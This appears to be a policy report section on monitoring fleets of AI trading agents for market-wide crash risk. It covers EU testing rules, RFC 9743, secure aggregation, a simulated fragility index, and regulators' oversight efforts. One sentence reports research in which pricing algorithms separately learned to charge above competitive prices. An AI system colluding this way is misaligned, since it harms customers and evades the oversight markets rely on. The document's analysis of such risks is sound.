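A model with sensible assumptions can still give the wrong answer if it leaves out something important. Kohli's simplified theory implied that slower trading would calm agents that react to volatility but not those that react to losses. In the full simulation, it helped more with the agents that react to losses, because the theory had left out turbulence that the agents didn't cause. The simulation's results could also fail to hold in a real market because of something the simulation left out.

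### What European trading firms must test

Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, the European Union already requires investment firms to test their trading algorithms. Before using a new or substantially changed algorithm, a firm must check that it doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must then introduce it under preset limits, such as limits on the number and value of orders.

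The firm must also assess its own systems every year, including stress tests with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume it reached in the previous six months. It needs a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue.

These rules would catch many faults within one firm, but a fleet spread over many firms could pass every test and still cause a crash. Suppose ten brokers run the same model, and none has sold more than 0.4% of a share's daily volume. Each tests its systems at 0.8%, which would move the price by 18 basis points. If bad news then makes each of them sell 0.8% at the same time, they sell 8% of the volume and the price falls by 57 basis points, a scenario none of them has tested. The firms' records may also come from six calm months, which reveal little about agents that sell only on bad news.

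The kill function doesn't fill the gap. If the agents' orders execute within a second, it has nothing left to cancel. An operator that shuts down its agents also stops any that were buying. A companion regulation requires exchanges to be able to handle twice the highest rate of messages they have recorded, which helps protect their computers from a fleet of agents but doesn't protect prices.

### How internet engineers judge a new rule

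A better model for population tests is RFC 9743, published in 2025 by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. It sets out how the IETF should judge a new congestion control algorithm. Engineers have to consider what happens when many connections use the algorithm, including whether they share capacity fairly and avoid a collapse, as well as how it affects connections that use existing algorithms and whether people can adopt it gradually.

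Google's BBR algorithm shows why mixed tests are necessary. Google was already using BBR for YouTube when Ranysha Ware and colleagues reported in 2019 that a single BBR connection could take about 40% of a link's capacity, even against 16 connections using older algorithms. An equal share would have been about 6%. A test with BBR alone could not have revealed this imbalance.

RFC 9743 applies to an algorithm no matter who runs it, so a fleet shared by many firms can still fall under it. But the IETF can only refuse to endorse an algorithm. It can't stop a company from using it. The RFC's criteria also suit published algorithms that rarely change, whereas an operator can change an AI agent's behavior by editing a sentence in its prompt, possibly without anyone repeating the tests. The criteria also don't cover cases where a shared news story makes thousands of agents start work at the same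 moment. A good regime for AI agents would need to address joint behavior, as the IETF's criteria do, and have legal force, as the EU's rules do.

### Measuring correlation without seeing clients

Tests before release can't cover every prompt and every kind of news, so somebody also has to monitor the agents after release. Brokers can't simply publish their clients' trades, but Kohli shows that a regulator can use a single daily total to estimate how alike the agents are.

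Each broker first divides every client's net trade by the usual size of that client's trades, so that the result has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let S be the sum of these results for all N clients at all brokers. If ρ is the average correlation between two clients' trades, then

Average of S² = N + N(N−1)ρ

The regulator knows the number of agents, N, and sees their net trade, S, every day, so it can solve for ρ, the correlation between their trades. The effective number of independent agents is N² divided by the average of S². With 200,000 clients, S is typically about 450 if the agents trade independently and about 110,000 if the correlation is 0.3.

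The brokers don't have to reveal their own totals either if they use a technique called *secure aggregation*. Each pair of brokers agrees on a secret number, which one adds to its total and the other subtracts. Suppose the brokers' totals are −500, −300 and +100. If the secret numbers are 840, 210 and 95, the brokers might report 550, −1,045 and −205. Each figure is meaningless on its own, but the secret numbers cancel when the figures are added, which gives the correct sum, −700.

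The system also adds random noise to the total to protect individual clients. Noise of typically about 1,000 easily hides one client, whose result is usually around 1, but hardly affects a total of 110,000. The regulator knows the variance of the noise and can subtract it. In Kohli's simulation with 100,000 clients, noise at the strictest privacy setting changed the estimated number of independent agents by only 0.2%, but it caused the participation breaker to restrict trading unnecessarily on many days. With ten million clients, the breaker worked as well as it did without noise.

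The estimate becomes precise only slowly, though. Even without noise, its standard error is about 31% after a month of trading days and 9% after a year. If agents become much more alike in a panic, the daily total will show heavy selling immediately, but the estimated correlation will rise only later. Secure aggregation also makes it harder to notice a broker that reports false figures. And a saver's agent that trades once in five years has no usual trade size to divide by.

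### A warning index

Correlation alone turns out to be a poor warning, because it takes no account of how much money the agents move. Kohli therefore proposes a fragility index based on the square-root law:

Fragility index = Yσ√s / (1 − κ)

Here σ is the market's daily volatility, s is the standard deviation of the agents' daily net trading as a share of market volume, κ is the loop gain, and Y is the constant from the square-root law. If Y is 1, σ is 2%, s is 1% and κ is close to zero, the index is 20 basis points. If s rises to 4%, the index doubles. A regulator can calculate all of this from market prices, an estimate of price impact and the agents' combined trades.

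To test the index, Kohli simulated 240 economies with randomly chosen settings, each for five years, and used measurements from the first half of each simulation to forecast the tail loss in the second half. Kohli fitted the forecasts on 160 economies and checked them on the other 80. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in losses that a forecast explains. A negative value means the forecast does worse than always guessing the average.

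| Measure | R² in the 80 unseen economies |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Variability of the agents' combined trading | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Similarity of the agents' opinions | 0.12 |
| Correlation between the agents' trades | 0.01 |
| Concentration of model providers | −0.01 |

Counting model providers did not help forecast a market-wide fall, although concentration still matters when one provider's model goes wrong. Such counts are also unreliable because agents can coordinate harmfully without sharing a supplier. AI Standards Lab cites research in which pricing algorithms separately learned to charge more than competitors normally would.

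The R² of 0.56 may overstate how well the index would predict losses in real markets, because the index assumes the square-root law and the simulated markets follow it. Even in those simulations, its forecasts were off by an average of 39 basis points, against a median loss of 87. The index could help a regulator notice growing danger, but nobody should use it to set a precise legal limit until it has predicted losses in a real market.

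Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, propose a measure of extreme losses. Both work in the Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. Their measure is based on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. They derive a minimum for it that remains however large the fleet becomes, similar to the minimum for the variance of a fleet's average action. A regulator can't yet use the measure to score a fleet, because their numbers are illustrative and they leave fitting it to real data as an open problem.

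Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that monitoring can't lower this minimum, and that regulators need to limit dependence on any one model beforehand. Part of their argument depends on assuming that review can't stop an irreversible action. That may be true of a single trade, but if a wave of selling lasts an hour, a monitor can still slow the later orders. Kohli's results also favor changing the agents' risk rules and trading speed over adding model providers.

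### Who is watching

Under EU rules, a trading firm's monitoring system must produce an alert within five seconds of a problem. Regulators gather information about AI across the whole market much more slowly. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In a survey it reported in October 2025, fewer than half of the responding authorities collected monitoring data on AI every year, and none did so more often. Only a few collected data on whether AI was causing correlated market movements.

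The FSB has since concentrated on individual firms. In a June consultation on responsible AI adoption, the FSB (2026) proposed 12 practices for financial institutions, which it said were not meant to become an international standard. However, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB also warned in the draft that shared models and data could lead to correlated behavior and herding.

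The advocacy group Better Markets argued in its *Response to Consultation* that such practices can't manage a risk that no single firm can see, and that firms have little incentive to manage a risk that mostly harms others. It asked for monitoring of the whole sector.

The final guidance, published on 15 October, tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a human for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A trigger based on the operator's combined orders might catch 200,000 sales of $20,000 each, which a trigger based on the size of each trade would not.

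MSP Advisory, another respondent, warned that if firms use AI monitors that share a blind spot, the monitors could miss the same problem at every institution at once. This risk is much lower for a program that adds up orders and compares the total with a limit.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are preparing a population test of their own. They will have language models manage portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). This could help show whether Kohli's findings hold for language models. The project will also look for the causes of correlated behavior, study how stress amplifies it and try out interventions, according to its poster. But the project is about how managers divide up a portfolio, so it may reveal less about thousands of savers' agents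 racing to sell within a minute.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in its November assessment that common technologies and providers were deepening the connections across the financial system. The same report shows how regulators often learn about crowded trades. It cites "market intelligence" for its view that hedge funds cutting their positions had helped to push up French government bond yields. Regulators can learn a lot by talking to hedge funds, but they would learn less from the owners of 200,000 savings agents, because each owner doesn't know what the other agents are doing.

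For the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a useful starting point for monitoring agents is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders for American shares and options from many brokers and exchanges. It links orders to brokers and accounts, but not to AI models. In the EU, firms' transaction reports include a code for any algorithm that made the trading decision within the firm, but each firm assigns its own codes, so the reports don't show when two brokers run the same model.

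A common list of model names would let regulators add up a fleet's trades across firms. It would work less well for downloadable models, which firms can modify and rename. If a fleet trades in several countries, no national regulator would see all of its trades.
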